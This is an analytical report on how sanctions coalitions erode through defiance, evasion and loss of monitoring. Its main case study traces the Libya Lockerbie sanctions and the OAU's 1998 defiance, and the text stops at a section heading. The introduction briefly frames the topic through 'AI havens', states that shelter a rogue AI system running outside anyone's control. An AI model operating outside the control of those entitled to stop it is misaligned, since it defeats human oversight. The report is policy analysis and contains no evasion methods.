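# How multilateral sanctions coalitions erode through defiance and evasion

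## What a sanctions coalition is and how it erodes

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, travel or diplomatic contact that governments impose on a state or group to change its conduct or limit what it can do. Governments have often imposed them on a harbouring state, one that shelters a person, group or system that others want surrendered or shut down. The harbouring state refuses to give up what it shelters, most of the world agrees to isolate it, and both sides wait. The outcome depends partly on whether the coalition outlasts the refusal, though a coalition can hold for years and still fail to achieve its aim. According to a study that the UN (2023) cites in a fact sheet on its own sanctions, targeted measures (those aimed at particular people, goods or services rather than a whole economy) coerced a change of behaviour in 10 percent of cases and constrained the target in 28 percent.

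People who work on AI safety now ask the same question about AI havens, which are states that knowingly let a rogue AI system operate on their territory or refuse to help shut it down. A rogue system is one running outside the control of anybody entitled to stop it. No government has yet faced sanctions for acting as an AI haven, so the evidence has to come from cases involving fugitives, weapons programmes and, most recently, computer chips.

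In this report, a sanctions coalition means all the states that apply the same sanctions to a target or are legally required to. Each of these states is a sender, and the one that pushes hardest for the sanctions is the primary sender. A coalition erodes when, over time, fewer of these states apply the sanctions or they apply them less strictly.

### How UN sanctions bind states

The widest coalitions rest on the UN Charter. If the Security Council determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists, it may order measures short of force under Article 41, from a partial interruption of trade to the severing of diplomatic relations. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the decision, including those without a seat on the Council.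 Under Article 103, this duty prevails over conflicting treaty obligations, such as an air-services treaty that requires a state to admit flights the sanctions forbid.

The verb in a Security Council resolution affects whether states are legally bound to act, as Kanetake explains in *United Nations Security Council 1267 on Measures Against the Taliban* (2016). In that resolution, adopted in October 1999, the Council "decides" that all states shall ground Taliban aircraft and freeze Taliban funds, which creates a duty under Article 25 of the UN Charter. It only "urges" them to consider further measures against Osama bin Laden, whom the Taliban were sheltering, so they were not legally required to do so.

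The Council has no customs service or banks, so each government has to turn the resolution into national rules and enforce them. According to *UN Sanctions* (2013), a guide by the research group Security Council Report, implementation typically fails where a state lacks either the capacity or the political will. National and regional courts can also block implementation. In July 2013 the EU's highest court upheld a ruling that the EU had to take a man off its version of the UN's Al-Qaida list, because the UN's procedures did not give him effective judicial protection.

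For most sets of sanctions, the Council creates a sanctions committee made up of all fifteen Council members. The committee keeps the lists of sanctioned people and firms and grants exemptions. It decides by consensus, so any one member can block a listing or an exemption. Often it circulates a proposal and treats five days of silence as approval. Exemptions can carry very detailed conditions. The UN's *Libya Committee* (1999), a statement on flights for the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, allowed the committee to approve a whole season of flights in advance. The aircraft could not belong to Libya, no Libyan body could profit from them, and inspectors had to check each plane at its home airport and at every stop. Exempted traffic like this is lawful, so an increase in it does not show that the sanctions are eroding.

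Sanctions committees in New York used to know little about what was happening at the border. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) traces the use of expert panels to fix this back to a commission that the Council set up in 1995 to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda. Later panels were modeled on the one for Angola. Robert Fowler, the Canadian diplomat who had chaired the Angola committee, saw that sanctions on the rebel group UNITA were largely unenforced, and he recommended that outside experts trace its arms, oil, diamonds and money. Their March 2000 report named private companies and sitting heads of state.

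A panel can embarrass a government but cannot compel it to act, and some governments refuse to cooperate. Where a panel reports through its committee, any committee member can hold the report back. The Council also has to renew each panel's mandate, usually every year, so any permanent member can end a panel by vetoing the renewal. Kapoor recounts that in 2023 Russia proposed dissolving the panel on Mali, failed, and then vetoed the renewal of the entire Mali sanctions regime.

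A member that ignores its sanctions obligations usually faces no penalty. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, but no comparable rule covers a state that disregards sanctions. The Assembly may expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but only if the Security Council recommends it, and any permanent member can veto that recommendation. Resolution 1267 asked states to prosecute people and companies within their own jurisdiction that violate sanctions, so enforcement depends on each government, and no one prosecutes a government that fails to act.

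For example, on 29 March 1997 a Libyan aircraft breached the flight ban on Libya by flying from Tripoli to Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. The Council met six days later for three minutes (UN, 1997), called the flight "totally unacceptable", and asked its committee to remind members of their obligations. It took no action against Saudi Arabia.

The Security Council sanctioned Liberia under President Charles Taylor for breaching the sanctions on Sierra Leone, a step that Security Council Report calls useful but very rare. More often, individual governments impose the penalty. Kapoor notes that after a panel accused Rwanda in 2012 of violating an arms embargo, the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and the EU suspended aid to it. Permanent members of the Council and their close partners have less to fear from either kind of penalty.

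### Article 50 and the cost of taking part

Sanctions cost some of the states that apply them far more than others, and the target's neighbours usually lose the most. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives any state that faces "special economic problems" from carrying out the Security Council's measures the right to consult the Council about a solution. It does not create a fund or a right to compensation.

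Early efforts to help states harmed by sanctions against another country were uneven, according to a report by the Secretary-General (UN, 1993). In December 1966 the Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence. Within weeks Portugal asked to discuss compensation for losses in its colony of Mozambique, and Malawi pointed to the problems caused by its geography. The Council took no specific action on either request. It did more for Zambia, sending a mission in 1973 to work out what the country would need to trade by other road, rail, air and sea routes. Donors covered that year's capital costs in full, but the UN's Economic and Social Council continued to record its concern that the help was insufficient. Aid also fell short for Mozambique, which cut all trade with Rhodesia in 1976, after its own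 independence. When the Council embargoed Iraq in 1990, 21 states sought help, and the report discusses Jordan's case first.

The Secretary-General thought that insulating such states would be fair and would also encourage them to cooperate. In a committee debate summarised by the UN (1999), China said that developing countries considered the UN obliged to set up a trust fund and a permanent mechanism for consultation.

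Complaints have since become scarce. Only one state reported special economic problems in the decade before 2022, according to the UN's political chief, who credited the Council's adjustments to its sanctions (Global Issues, *Security Council sanctions*, 2022). That is plausible, since freezing one general's bank account does little harm to neighbouring countries. But governments may also have learned from Rhodesia and Iraq that asking for help brings little, and the number of requests alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

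### Coalitions outside the UN

Many sanctions have no Security Council resolution behind them. The EU imposed sanctions on Syria after civil war broke out in 2011, although the Council had adopted none, as the Académie de Géopolitique de Paris, a French think tank, points out. EU law required only EU members to apply those measures. An ad hoc coalition has an even weaker basis, because its members agree to act in parallel, each under its own law, and no treaty body can order any of them to continue. The export controls on AI chips, which the United States introduced in 2022 and a few allies partly matched, are an example.

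A UN member that resumes trade banned by UN sanctions breaks international law, while a government that leaves an ad hoc coalition only changes its policy. Backsliding, the usual term for a sender's return to dealing with the target after agreeing to sanctions, can therefore be legal. An ad hoc coalition also has no committee to settle arguments over exemptions and no UN panel to report on breaches, but no rival power can use a veto to block it at the start or end it later. Its cohesion depends heavily on the primary sender, which can set an example, offer inducements, or threaten secondary sanctions (penalties on third parties that deal with the target).

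### Six forms of erosion

Coalitions lose strength in at least six ways, and several of them often happen at once.

1. Collective defiance: a group of governments announces that it will stop applying sanctions that bind it, as African states did in June 1998 over the flight ban on Libya.
2. Defiance by a single government: South Africa went on trading openly with Rhodesia after the Council had made sanctions mandatory.
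3. Tolerated evasion: traders or officials breach the sanctions covertly and their government lets them. The Council banned charcoal exports from Somalia in February 2012, yet by Security Council Report's account they rose from 9 million sacks a year in 2011 to 24 million in 2013, with investigators naming firms and routes to Dubai and nobody acting on the names.
4. Loss of monitoring: the sanctions stay in force but the reporting stops, as happened with North Korea in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts.
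5. Refusal to recognise the sanctions as valid: Russia and China treated the UN sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025 as having no legal force.
6. Relaxation by the primary sender: in July 2025 the United States agreed to license sales to China of the H20, an AI chip made by the American firm Nvidia, which it had restricted in April.

Of these, tolerated evasion is the hardest to date or count, because the people involved hide it. Panels of experts exist largely to find it, so when a coalition loses its monitoring, evasion becomes safer but the coalition will probably appear healthier because less evasion is recorded.

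It is also hard to tell whether a government tolerates evasion or cannot stop it. Ibrahim Bah, an arms and diamond trader under a UN travel ban, was living in Freetown in 2013. Sierra Leone's government was obliged to apply the ban, but in July it secretly sent him to Senegal without an escort. Security Council Report suggests that some apparent sanctions-busting is perhaps better described as an absence of enforcement, and gives this case as its example. The effect on the target is the same either way, but the difference matters to the senders because training and money may help a government that is unable to enforce sanctions and will not help one that is unwilling.

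A coverage gap is trade or finance that helps the target but that the sanctions never prohibited. Resolution 1267 covered Taliban aircraft and the funds that the committee designated, but it did not close the road from Pakistan, so a lorry carrying ordinary goods into Afghanistan did not violate it. Senders who mistake a gap for a breach will choose the wrong remedy, because stricter enforcement does not stop lawful trade. Closing a gap requires a new decision, which in the UN Security Council takes nine votes and no veto. A gap that existed from the start is not erosion, however much it helps the target, because nobody has stopped doing what they agreed to do.

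### Measuring a coalition's strength

The number of states legally bound to apply sanctions is close to useless as a measure of a coalition. For a mandatory UN measure addressed to all states, that number includes all 193 UN members from adoption until the Council lifts the sanctions, whether or not they comply. It also gives a distant island the same weight as the country that controls the target's only railway. Even the Council's leading members may not comply. Security Council Report cites a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Uppsala University of arms embargoes that the Council threatened between 1990 and 2006. The study found that in about three quarters of cases, a permanent member undermined the embargo's credibility by supplying arms or speaking publicly against it.

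A better measure is the share of the target's relevant trade that the coalition has cut, where "relevant" means the goods, money or services the target needs in order to keep refusing. If $w_i$ is the share of that trade that state $i$ accounted for before the sanctions, and $c_i$ is the fraction of it that the state has stopped, then the share cut is

$$S = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

In an invented example, 150 distant states supply 20 percent of a target's fuel and three neighbours supply the other 80 percent. If the distant states stop selling and the neighbours each cut their sales by a tenth, then $S = 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28$, and 72 percent of the fuel still arrives even though 98 percent of the suppliers have stopped selling. Any of those neighbours might be a lifeline state, a third state whose trade, aid or territory lets the target withstand the sanctions.

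The share of trade cut off overstates the damage when the target can buy elsewhere, so analysts also need to measure the cost of replacement, which is the extra price, delay and loss of quality the target accepts when it turns to other suppliers or smugglers. Rhodesia kept its economy going by selling exports under false certificates of origin and bringing in cash illicitly. A target that loses most of its trade but replaces it at a markup of 5 percent is in less trouble than one that loses a single component nobody else makes. Replacement cost also roughly reflects tolerated evasion, because the markup tends to fall when more smugglers compete and fewer officials interfere, even if every government still professes to comply.

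A target's decision to hold out depends partly on how long it expects the sanctions to last. Ignoring discounting, suppose that it values what it shelters at $V$, that the sanctions cost it $k$ a month, and that it expects them to last $T$ more months. Holding out makes sense to it as long as $V > kT$. If one public defection persuades it that the sanctions will collapse in 12 months rather than 60, the expected cost of refusing falls by four fifths, even though hardly any trade has moved yet. The decision also depends on whether the target believes that complying would end the sanctions. Resolution 1267 provided for the sanctions to end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over bin Laden. A target that doubts such a promise sees nothing to gain by complying, and may hold out even against a coalition that it expects to last.

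None of these quantities is easy to observe. Trade statistics miss smuggling, black-market price data are patchy, and analysts have to infer a government's expectations from its statements, its stockpiles and the length of the contracts it signs.

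## Libya, 1992 to June 1998: from pilgrimage flights to the African decision

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Nine months later another bomb brought down a French airliner, UTA flight 772, over Niger. In November 1991 American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdel Basset al-Megrahi and Lamen Khalifa Fhimah, with the Lockerbie bombing, and Libya refused to hand them over. Its foreign minister later told the Security Council that Libyan law did not allow the extradition of citizens and that the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, entitled Libya to try the men itself (United Nations, *Hears of Arab League Proposal for Trial Of Libyan Suspects*, 1998).

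*Security Council resolution 748* (1992) required Libya to meet the American, British and French demands, which included surrendering the suspects, disclosing what it knew and paying compensation, and to renounce terrorism "by concrete actions". From 15 April 1992 all states had to turn away aircraft flying to or from Libya, stop supplying and servicing Libyan planes, end arms sales and reduce the staff of Libyan embassies. Resolution 883, of November 1993, froze some Libyan assets abroad, tightened the air embargo and banned certain equipment for oil terminals and refineries. *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Libya* (1993), in the trade journal MEES, noted that the new measures did not directly restrict oil exports, though a shortage of parts might eventually hamper them. Libya earned nearly $10 billion from oil in 1997, according to the American ambassador to the UN in *Bill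 Richardson Remarks to UNSC on Libya March 20* (USIS, 1998). The sanctions also did not cover food, medicine or clothing, and Libya's land and sea borders stayed open.

Oil income was therefore a gap in the sanctions from the beginning, not a result of their erosion. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, set out to break the flight ban. It was an easy target because it needed the cooperation of every government with an airport in range. If a single state let Libyan airliners land, their passengers could change planes there and fly on to anywhere.

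African support for the ban was weak even in 1992. The Security Council passed Resolution 748 by ten votes to none, but its three African members (Cape Verde, Morocco and Zimbabwe) abstained, as did China and India. All five were still obliged to apply the resolution.

### The flights of 1995 to 1997

Gaddafi began his challenge to the flight ban with pilgrims. In April 1995, after threatening for weeks to fly Muslims to Mecca on Libyan airliners, he sent a Boeing 727 from Tripoli with a reported 150 passengers. Egypt lay on the route and Saudi Arabia at the end of it, so one of them would have to turn back pilgrims or break the ban. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. to Permit Libyans to Fly to Mecca*, Egypt avoided that choice when the Security Council agreed without a vote, while the plane was in the air, to let EgyptAir carry up to 6,000 pilgrims to Jeddah on 45 flights.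 UN inspectors would be present at take-off and at stopovers. The Libyan plane landed at Tobruk, 60 miles short of the Egyptian border. The Council's president said his colleagues had not discussed it, but added that any flight by a Libyan aircraft would be a violation.

EgyptAir's flights were lawful, but the Council had granted an exemption on the same day that Gaddafi threatened a breach, which can't have discouraged him from trying again.

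He did so the following spring. On 16 April 1996 a Libyan aircraft flew all the way from Tripoli to Jeddah. Two days later the Council met for two minutes while its president read a statement, published by the United Nations in *Security Council Says Flight of Libyan Aircraft to Jeddah Clear Violation* (1996). The statement called the flight "totally unacceptable" and promised to review the matter "should further violations occur". Libya repeated the flight in March 1997. According to the text the UN released, the Council reused almost all of its earlier wording but dropped the promise of a review.

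Pilgrims did not need these flights. Richardson told the Council in 1998 that it had approved direct flights to Jeddah on foreign aircraft for three years running, and that more Libyans had flown to Mecca since the sanctions began than ever before. Libya was probably challenging the ban itself, at a time when enforcing it would look worst.

Between the two Jeddah flights, a Libyan-registered plane made a trip with no stated religious purpose. The trip followed a dispute over Steve Fossett, an American balloonist trying to fly around the world, whom Libya had refused to let cross its airspace. When a State Department spokesman criticised the refusal, Libya wrote to the Council on 17 January 1997 that it would let Fossett through, open its airports to all aircraft and have Libyan Arab Airways resume flights to every country. Four days later the plane landed in Accra, the capital of Ghana, and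 it later departed. *Security Council Says Libya's Decision to Resume International Flights Is Violation* (1997) reproduces the Council's reply of 29 January. The Council pointed out that Resolution 748 had never prohibited flights over Libya, so Libya had no grounds for complaint about the balloon flight. It asked the sanctions committee to follow up the Accra flight and reminded member states of their obligations.

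In May 1997 Gaddafi himself flew to Niger and Nigeria with what *Libya violates sanctions* (Mail & Guardian, 1997) called a flotilla of aircraft. Libya described the trip as "a religious one, 100 percent" and warned the Council not to interfere. Its UN mission in New York added, in *Letter dated 19 May 1997 from the Permanent Representative* (1997), that nobody had officially told it how the leader had travelled. Niger and Nigeria both denied knowingly breaching the sanctions. The UN Security Council (1997) took note of all three governments' letters and restated the paragraph of resolution 748 that obliges states to refuse landing to aircraft from Libya.

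That paragraph binds the country where the aircraft lands. Saudi Arabia, Ghana, Niger and Nigeria all had a duty to turn the planes away, yet the Council reserved its sharpest criticism for Libya and only reminded member states of their obligations. It could have gone further, since Resolution 748 gave the sanctions committee the task of recommending "appropriate measures in response to violations", but each of these flights led only to a statement. The short meetings are weaker evidence of indifference than they seem, because Council members normally agree on such texts in private beforehand. Even so, by mid-1997 any government deciding whether to receive a Libyan plane could see that no earlier host had been penalized.

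The denials from Niger and Nigeria also show that the rule still had some influence, since both governments wanted the Council to believe that they had not meant to break it. The Arab League was already more open about its defiance. In September 1997, according to the news agency IPS, its 22 members agreed in Cairo not to observe the travel ban for humanitarian flights, pilgrimages and regional trips by Libya's leaders. African heads of government adopted a similar list of exceptions nine months later.

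Nelson Mandela, then president of South Africa, complied with the flight ban when he visited Gaddafi in October 1997. He entered Libya by road from Tunisia, and because the sanctions had never closed the land border, the Council had no violation to condemn. Libya still gained a visit from one of Africa's most respected statesmen, and his detour drew attention to the ban.

### From requests for relief to the debate of March 1998

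The Organization of African Unity (OAU), the predecessor of the African Union, had asked for relief in 1993 and again in 1995. Mali's ambassador later told the Council that the OAU's resolutions had invited it to revise the Libya measures with a view to lifting them, and had invited all the parties to negotiate. In September 1997, ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, declared that the measures were no longer justifiable and urged the Council to review them. Both organisations were asking the Council to change its decision, which implied that their members would obey it in the meantime.

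The OAU and the Arab League also proposed three compromises on the trial: the Council could choose a neutral country for it, Scottish judges could hold it at The Hague under Scottish law, or the UN could set up a special tribunal there. Libya accepted all three options, but Britain and the United States did not agree to any of them.

A ruling by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, gave Libya's supporters a new argument on 27 February 1998. Libya had sued the United States and the United Kingdom on 3 March 1992, claiming that their demand for the Lockerbie suspects breached its rights under the Montreal Convention. The two countries asked the Court to dismiss the case without a full hearing. The United Nations' *Letter dated 16 March 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998), a joint letter from their ambassadors, explains how the Court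 responded to their three objections. The Court rejected the first, that no real dispute existed under the Convention. It also rejected the second, that the Security Council's resolutions made the claims inadmissible, because jurisdiction and admissibility depend on the position when a case begins and Libya had filed before resolution 748. The third objection was that the resolutions overrode any rights Libya had and left the Court nothing to decide, and the Court postponed that question until it heard the case in full.

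Libya had won only the right to argue its case. The Court had not ruled that the sanctions were invalid, or that the men should be tried in Libya, The Hague or anywhere else. But the ambassadors understated the judgments' importance by calling them purely procedural, since their governments had tried and failed to use the Council's resolutions to end the case.

The Council left the sanctions in place at its regular review on 6 March. Two weeks later, at Libya's request, it held a day-long debate on them, the first public one since 1992 according to IPS's *Families, Security Council Argue Lockerbie Case* (1998). The debate could not change the review's outcome, but it showed publicly that the coalition was divided.

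The United States, Britain and France wanted Libya to comply, as did the rest of the European Union and ten other European states, for which the British ambassador also spoke. Japan, Portugal and Sweden, all on the Council, took the same position. Russia wanted humanitarian exemptions to take effect immediately, while China wanted the sanctions lifted as soon as possible. Kenya, Gabon and the Gambia, the African members, pressed for the compromise on the trial. In the afternoon 30 more governments spoke, and the United Nations' *Council Asked to Suspend Sanctions Pending World Court Ruling* (1998) records none of them backing the American and British position on where to hold the trial. These governments are a skewed sample of the UN's members because they chose to attend a debate that Libya wanted, though they included India, Indonesia, Egypt and Nigeria.

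Several speakers overstated the Court's ruling. Zimbabwe's ambassador said it had effectively ended the argument over jurisdiction, and Nigeria's took it to mean that the Council should never have imposed sanctions. Ghana's said more cautiously that it appeared to weaken the foundations of the sanctions. The United Nations' *United States Press Conference* (1998) reports that when a reporter asked Richardson whether the ruling made any difference, he replied that the Security Council held the "operative jurisdiction".

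No African speaker is recorded that day as saying that his government would stop applying the sanctions, but the British ambassador, Sir John Weston, evidently saw that some might. He accused Libya of enlisting other UN members in its non-compliance and hoped that the OAU and the Arab League would not let themselves be used to undermine the Council. Egypt's ambassador warned that the Council's "perfunctory" reviews could eventually lead to a constitutional crisis.

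### The OAU decision, clause by clause

The heads of state and government of the Organization of African Unity (OAU) met in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, from 8 to 10 June 1998. Their decision on Libya has a preamble and five clauses and takes up little more than a page of the OAU's *Declaration and Decisions Adopted by the Thirty-Fourth Ordinary Session of the Assembly* (1998).

In the preamble they thanked Libya for its initiatives and regretted that Britain and the United States had not responded to the efforts of others. They also welcomed the "positive response" of the victims' families. But the families were divided. A British group was willing to accept a trial at The Hague, but IPS had reported in March that two major American groups rejected the idea, and the president of one called it "not a negotiable issue".

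Clause 1 was a request for the Council to suspend the sanctions until the ICJ gave its verdict. As with earlier requests, any state could support it without breaking the law.

Clause 2 set out the ultimatum that OAU members would stop complying with resolutions 748 and 883 from September 1998 unless Washington and London agreed by July to a trial in a neutral third country. The Council reviewed the sanctions every 120 days and the next review was due in July, so the OAU had in effect tied its deadline to the Council's calendar. The ultimatum covered both resolutions in full, including the arms embargo and the asset freeze as well as the restrictions on flights. The OAU's condition was much narrower than the Council's. Resolution 748 also required Libya to renounce terrorism, disclose evidence and pay compensation, but the OAU's leaders made their compliance depend only on agreement about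 where the trial would be held.

Clause 3 took effect immediately and carried no conditions. The OAU and its members would ignore the sanctions "on moral and religious grounds" wherever these affected religious obligations, humanitarian emergencies or the OAU's own statutory business. The first two categories overlapped heavily with flights that the sanctions committee already approved. But a government that followed clause 3 would now decide for itself instead of asking the committee first, and the committee could no longer insist on foreign aircraft or inspections. The exception for OAU business had no counterpart in resolution 748. It could cover official travel to Tripoli, and African presidents used it within weeks.

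In Clause 4, the OAU told its Committee of Five, which had already met the foreign secretary in Britain, to continue its work. In Clause 5, it instructed its Secretary-General to monitor how members carried out the decision and to report to the next session of "the Council". *Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Dorda, 1998), which Libya's ambassador sent to New York, contains a copy with the phrase "the Security Council". The OAU more likely meant its own Council of Ministers, which met in sessions and prepared the summits. If so, African governments intended to supervise their own defiance.

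The two tiers suited a group whose members differed in how much they would risk. A cautious government could receive a pilgrimage flight under clause 3 and wait to see what happened in September. Clause 2 gave Britain and the United States three months to prevent a wider breach of the sanctions. Acting together probably also protected the members, because donors could suspend aid to one country that received a Libyan plane, but punishing most of a continent would harm the donors' own interests and look vindictive.

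### The legal grounds

The heads of government said they were entitled to disobey because the two resolutions violated Articles 27(3), 33 and 36(3) of the UN Charter.

Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. The rule did not apply to resolution 748, which the Council adopted under Chapter VII, the chapter on threats to the peace. Parties to the dispute could therefore vote. Ten members voted in favour, including Britain, the United States and France, and nine votes were required. The resolution would have failed if all three had abstained, or even if only Britain and the United States had.

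Article 33 requires the parties to a dispute to try negotiation, arbitration, court proceedings and other peaceful means "first of all". Pakistan's ambassador had asked in March whether anybody had exhausted these before the Council imposed sanctions. The question was reasonable, since Libya had called for arbitration under the Montreal Convention. But Article 33, which is part of Chapter VI, places the duty on the disputing states and does not oblige the Council to wait for them once it has found a threat to the peace.

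Under Article 36(3), when the Council recommends how to settle a dispute, it should bear in mind that legal disputes should as a general rule go to the ICJ. Resolution 748 was an order, not a recommendation, and a "general rule" allows exceptions.

All three arguments therefore depend on the claim that the Council was not entitled to treat Lockerbie as a threat to the peace. Libya's foreign minister argued this in March, saying that the bombing had taken place years before the resolutions and that suspicion of two individuals could not threaten international peace. If he was right, resolution 748 was in substance a Chapter VI measure, though adopted under Chapter VII, and the OAU's objections regain much of their force. But the Council had based its finding on Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and answer the requests, which was still going on in 1992, and the Charter authorizes the Council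 to decide what counts as a threat.

Britain and the United States relied on Articles 25 and 103, and pointed out that in April 1992 the ICJ had refused to restrain the Council, holding that resolution 748 was on its face binding and prevailed over the Montreal Convention. The French ambassador said that the judgments of 1998 in no way affected the Council's actions. These arguments were a strong answer to Libya's claims under the Convention but a less complete answer to the OAU, which alleged a conflict with the Charter itself. Article 103 settles conflicts between the Charter and other agreements, and Article 25 obliges members to carry out decisions "in accordance with the present Charter".

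The Charter does not specify who decides whether the Council has exceeded its powers. Libya had asked the ICJ to declare the resolutions invalid, and in June 1998 the Court had yet to rule. The OAU's leaders had a respectable case for suspending the sanctions until it did, as clause 1 requested, but a poor one for ignoring them, because that let each regional bloc decide which Council decisions bound its members. Clause 2 also referred to a trial in a neutral country "pursuant to the verdict" of the Court, which had given no such verdict.

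### Why African governments chose defiance

The decision itself gives money lost through the sanctions as a motive, citing losses to "a number of other African peoples". In the March debate Morocco's ambassador said that Moroccan citizens had suffered, and the ambassadors of Tunisia and Sudan spoke of the consequences for neighbouring states. The UN's summary gives no figures for this harm. Resolution 748 had told the sanctions committee to pay special attention to appeals from neighbours under Article 50, which carries no right to compensation. Financial losses fit as a motive for the countries around Libya, but much less well for Namibia, Zimbabwe and Tanzania, which spoke just as firmly despite being thousands of kilometres away.

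Those three had other reasons to listen to Gaddafi. Libya had supported liberation movements in southern Africa, and its foreign minister reminded the Council of that record while denying that it amounted to terrorism. According to Richardson, Libya was also the richest country in Africa per head, and the coverage gap left it with oil revenue to spend on friends. A speaker at the American press conference warned that Americans would turn their backs on the UN if it abandoned justice for "regional, religious, monetary" or other reasons. Libyan aid and lobbying very likely helped, but it is hard to establish how many votes they changed, and governments could have held their objections to the sanctions without being paid.

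One complaint was about the Council's procedure. Under resolution 748 the sanctions would continue until the Council decided that Libya had complied, so any permanent member could use its veto to keep them in place indefinitely, and three of the five were the states making the demands. Japan's ambassador counted 18 reviews by March 1998, none of which had lifted any of the sanctions. Iraq's ambassador, whose own country was under sanctions, asked why ending them took a consensus when imposing them had not. Tanzania's ambassador said more politely that the Council would gain legitimacy by giving way. Governments without a permanent seat were objecting to how the procedure would work in every future case as well as in Libya's.

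The refusal to compromise on the trial's location probably did most to win over cautious governments, because it let them support Libya without defending the bombing. Britain had serious reasons for refusing. Weston asked whether people accused of terrorism should now be able to choose where they stood trial, and he feared that a move abroad would give Libya another chance to delay. UN experts had found that the two men would get a fair trial in Scotland. But Libya had said that it objected only to the location, not to Scottish law or judges, and Ghana and India were hard to persuade that six years of sanctions should continue over that. India's ambassador told the Council that the place should not matter as long as the accused faced trial and proper punishment. Britain and the United States agreed to a Scottish court outside Scotland in a letter of 24 August (United Nations, 1998), a week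 before the OAU's September deadline.

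## Libya after June 1998: presidents fly to Tripoli and the terms change

Hosni Mubarak of Egypt was the first president known to have flown to Libya after the OAU summit, and he obtained a UN exemption beforehand. Gaddafi had hip surgery on Monday 6 July 1998, and Mubarak flew in later that week with several ministers and a medical team. *Mubarak gets U.N. exemption to fly to Libya* (Associated Press, 1998) dates the flight to Thursday 9 July, while *Mubarak Flies To Libya With UN OK* (MEES, 1998) gives 8 July. Egypt described the trip as a check on Gaddafi's health. A UN spokesman said that the sanctions committee had never approved such a flight before and generally granted waivers only for humanitarian purposes. On his many earlier visits since 1992, Mubarak had driven across the border.

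The medical grounds were weak, since Libya's news agency reported that Gaddafi had resumed normal work on the Wednesday. The committee may have preferred to stretch the humanitarian exemption rather than risk Egypt breaking the ban, much as the Council had done in 1995 when it let EgyptAir carry pilgrims. Egypt stayed within the rules, but Libyan television still broadcast the Egyptian president's visit live.

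By 27 July, three African leaders had flown directly into Libya in defiance of the sanctions, and Libya was urging Arab states to do the same, according to MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998). One of the three leaders was Blaise Compaoré, president of Burkina Faso, who had hosted the summit and was the OAU's chairman that year. He landed in Tripoli on 20 July, and diplomats on the sanctions committee reportedly said he had no permission.

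President Ahmed Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone also visited Libya that month. Fofana (1998), in *Libya Lends A Helping Hand*, reported that Kabbah came home with promises of rice, petrol and diesel. Fofana did not mention how Kabbah had travelled, so it is unclear whether he was another of the three.

The presidents' flights to Tripoli were harder to excuse than Gaddafi's 1997 flights to Niger and Nigeria, after which both governments could deny having knowingly breached the sanctions. A president who flew to Tripoli could not claim that his government did not know the destination, and resolution 748 required the country he left to stop the aircraft.

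The flights continued into the winter. IRIN, a UN humanitarian news service, reported one by Laurent Kabila, president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in its bulletin of 24 September. Two short Mail & Guardian reports, *Mugabe defies Libya ban* (1998) and *Museveni flies to Libya* (1998), describe the later flights.

| Date | Who flew | Purpose | Response in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 July 1998 | Hosni Mubarak, Egypt | Gaddafi's health | Exemption granted beforehand |
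| By 27 July | Three African leaders, including Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso (20 July) | Visits soon after the OAU summit | No permission for Compaoré |
| 19 or 20 September | Laurent Kabila, Democratic Republic of the Congo | To consolidate support in the region | No response to this flight on record |
| 21 November | Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe, by private aircraft | "Latest developments on the African continent" | General concern about the growing number of flights |
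| 25–26 December | Laurent Kabila | Talks with Gaddafi | No response on record |
| 27 December | Yoweri Museveni, Uganda | The war in the Congo | No response on record |

The list is incomplete. The Mail & Guardian wrote in November that the number of African countries violating the embargo had risen sharply since September.

### The response in New York

The Council discussed "several violations" of the flight ban on 18 September, a day or two before Kabila's first trip. The Council's members asked the chairman of the sanctions committee to hold further talks with the states concerned and report back, according to the UN Security Council's *Assessment of the Work of the Security Council* (1998) for that month. The Council's president told the press that members were concerned. Six days later Compaoré, as chairman of the OAU, addressed the Council at a ministerial meeting on Africa.

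The committee's chairman reported on compliance and exemptions at the next sanctions review, on 29 October. The UN Security Council's (1998) press statement afterwards mentioned the committee's efforts to ease the pilgrimage flights and repeated the call on Libya to comply. It proposed no action against the governments whose presidents had flown to Libya. The Council's assessment for December, when Kabila and Museveni made their visits, does not mention Libya.

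The Council was busy that December with American and British air strikes on Iraq and the loss of a UN aircraft over Angola. Its members still debated whether the OAU could hold a refugee conference in Sudan, which was under separate sanctions, and failed to agree. They would probably have been at least as divided over a proposal to punish presidents for flying to Libya.

Neither these records nor the press reports of the flights mention a penalty against any state. A donor could still have punished a state by holding up a loan without telling the Council. In Sierra Leone, a newspaper columnist quoted by Fofana warned that embracing Gaddafi too warmly would annoy the United States and threaten money from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. But Western diplomats in Freetown had made no immediate response, and Libyan investors kept visiting.

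Punishing the presidents would also have been awkward because the Council was relying on the OAU and regional leaders to mediate in the Congo, where several of those who flew to Tripoli were fighting each other.

### The trial offer and the OAU's deadline

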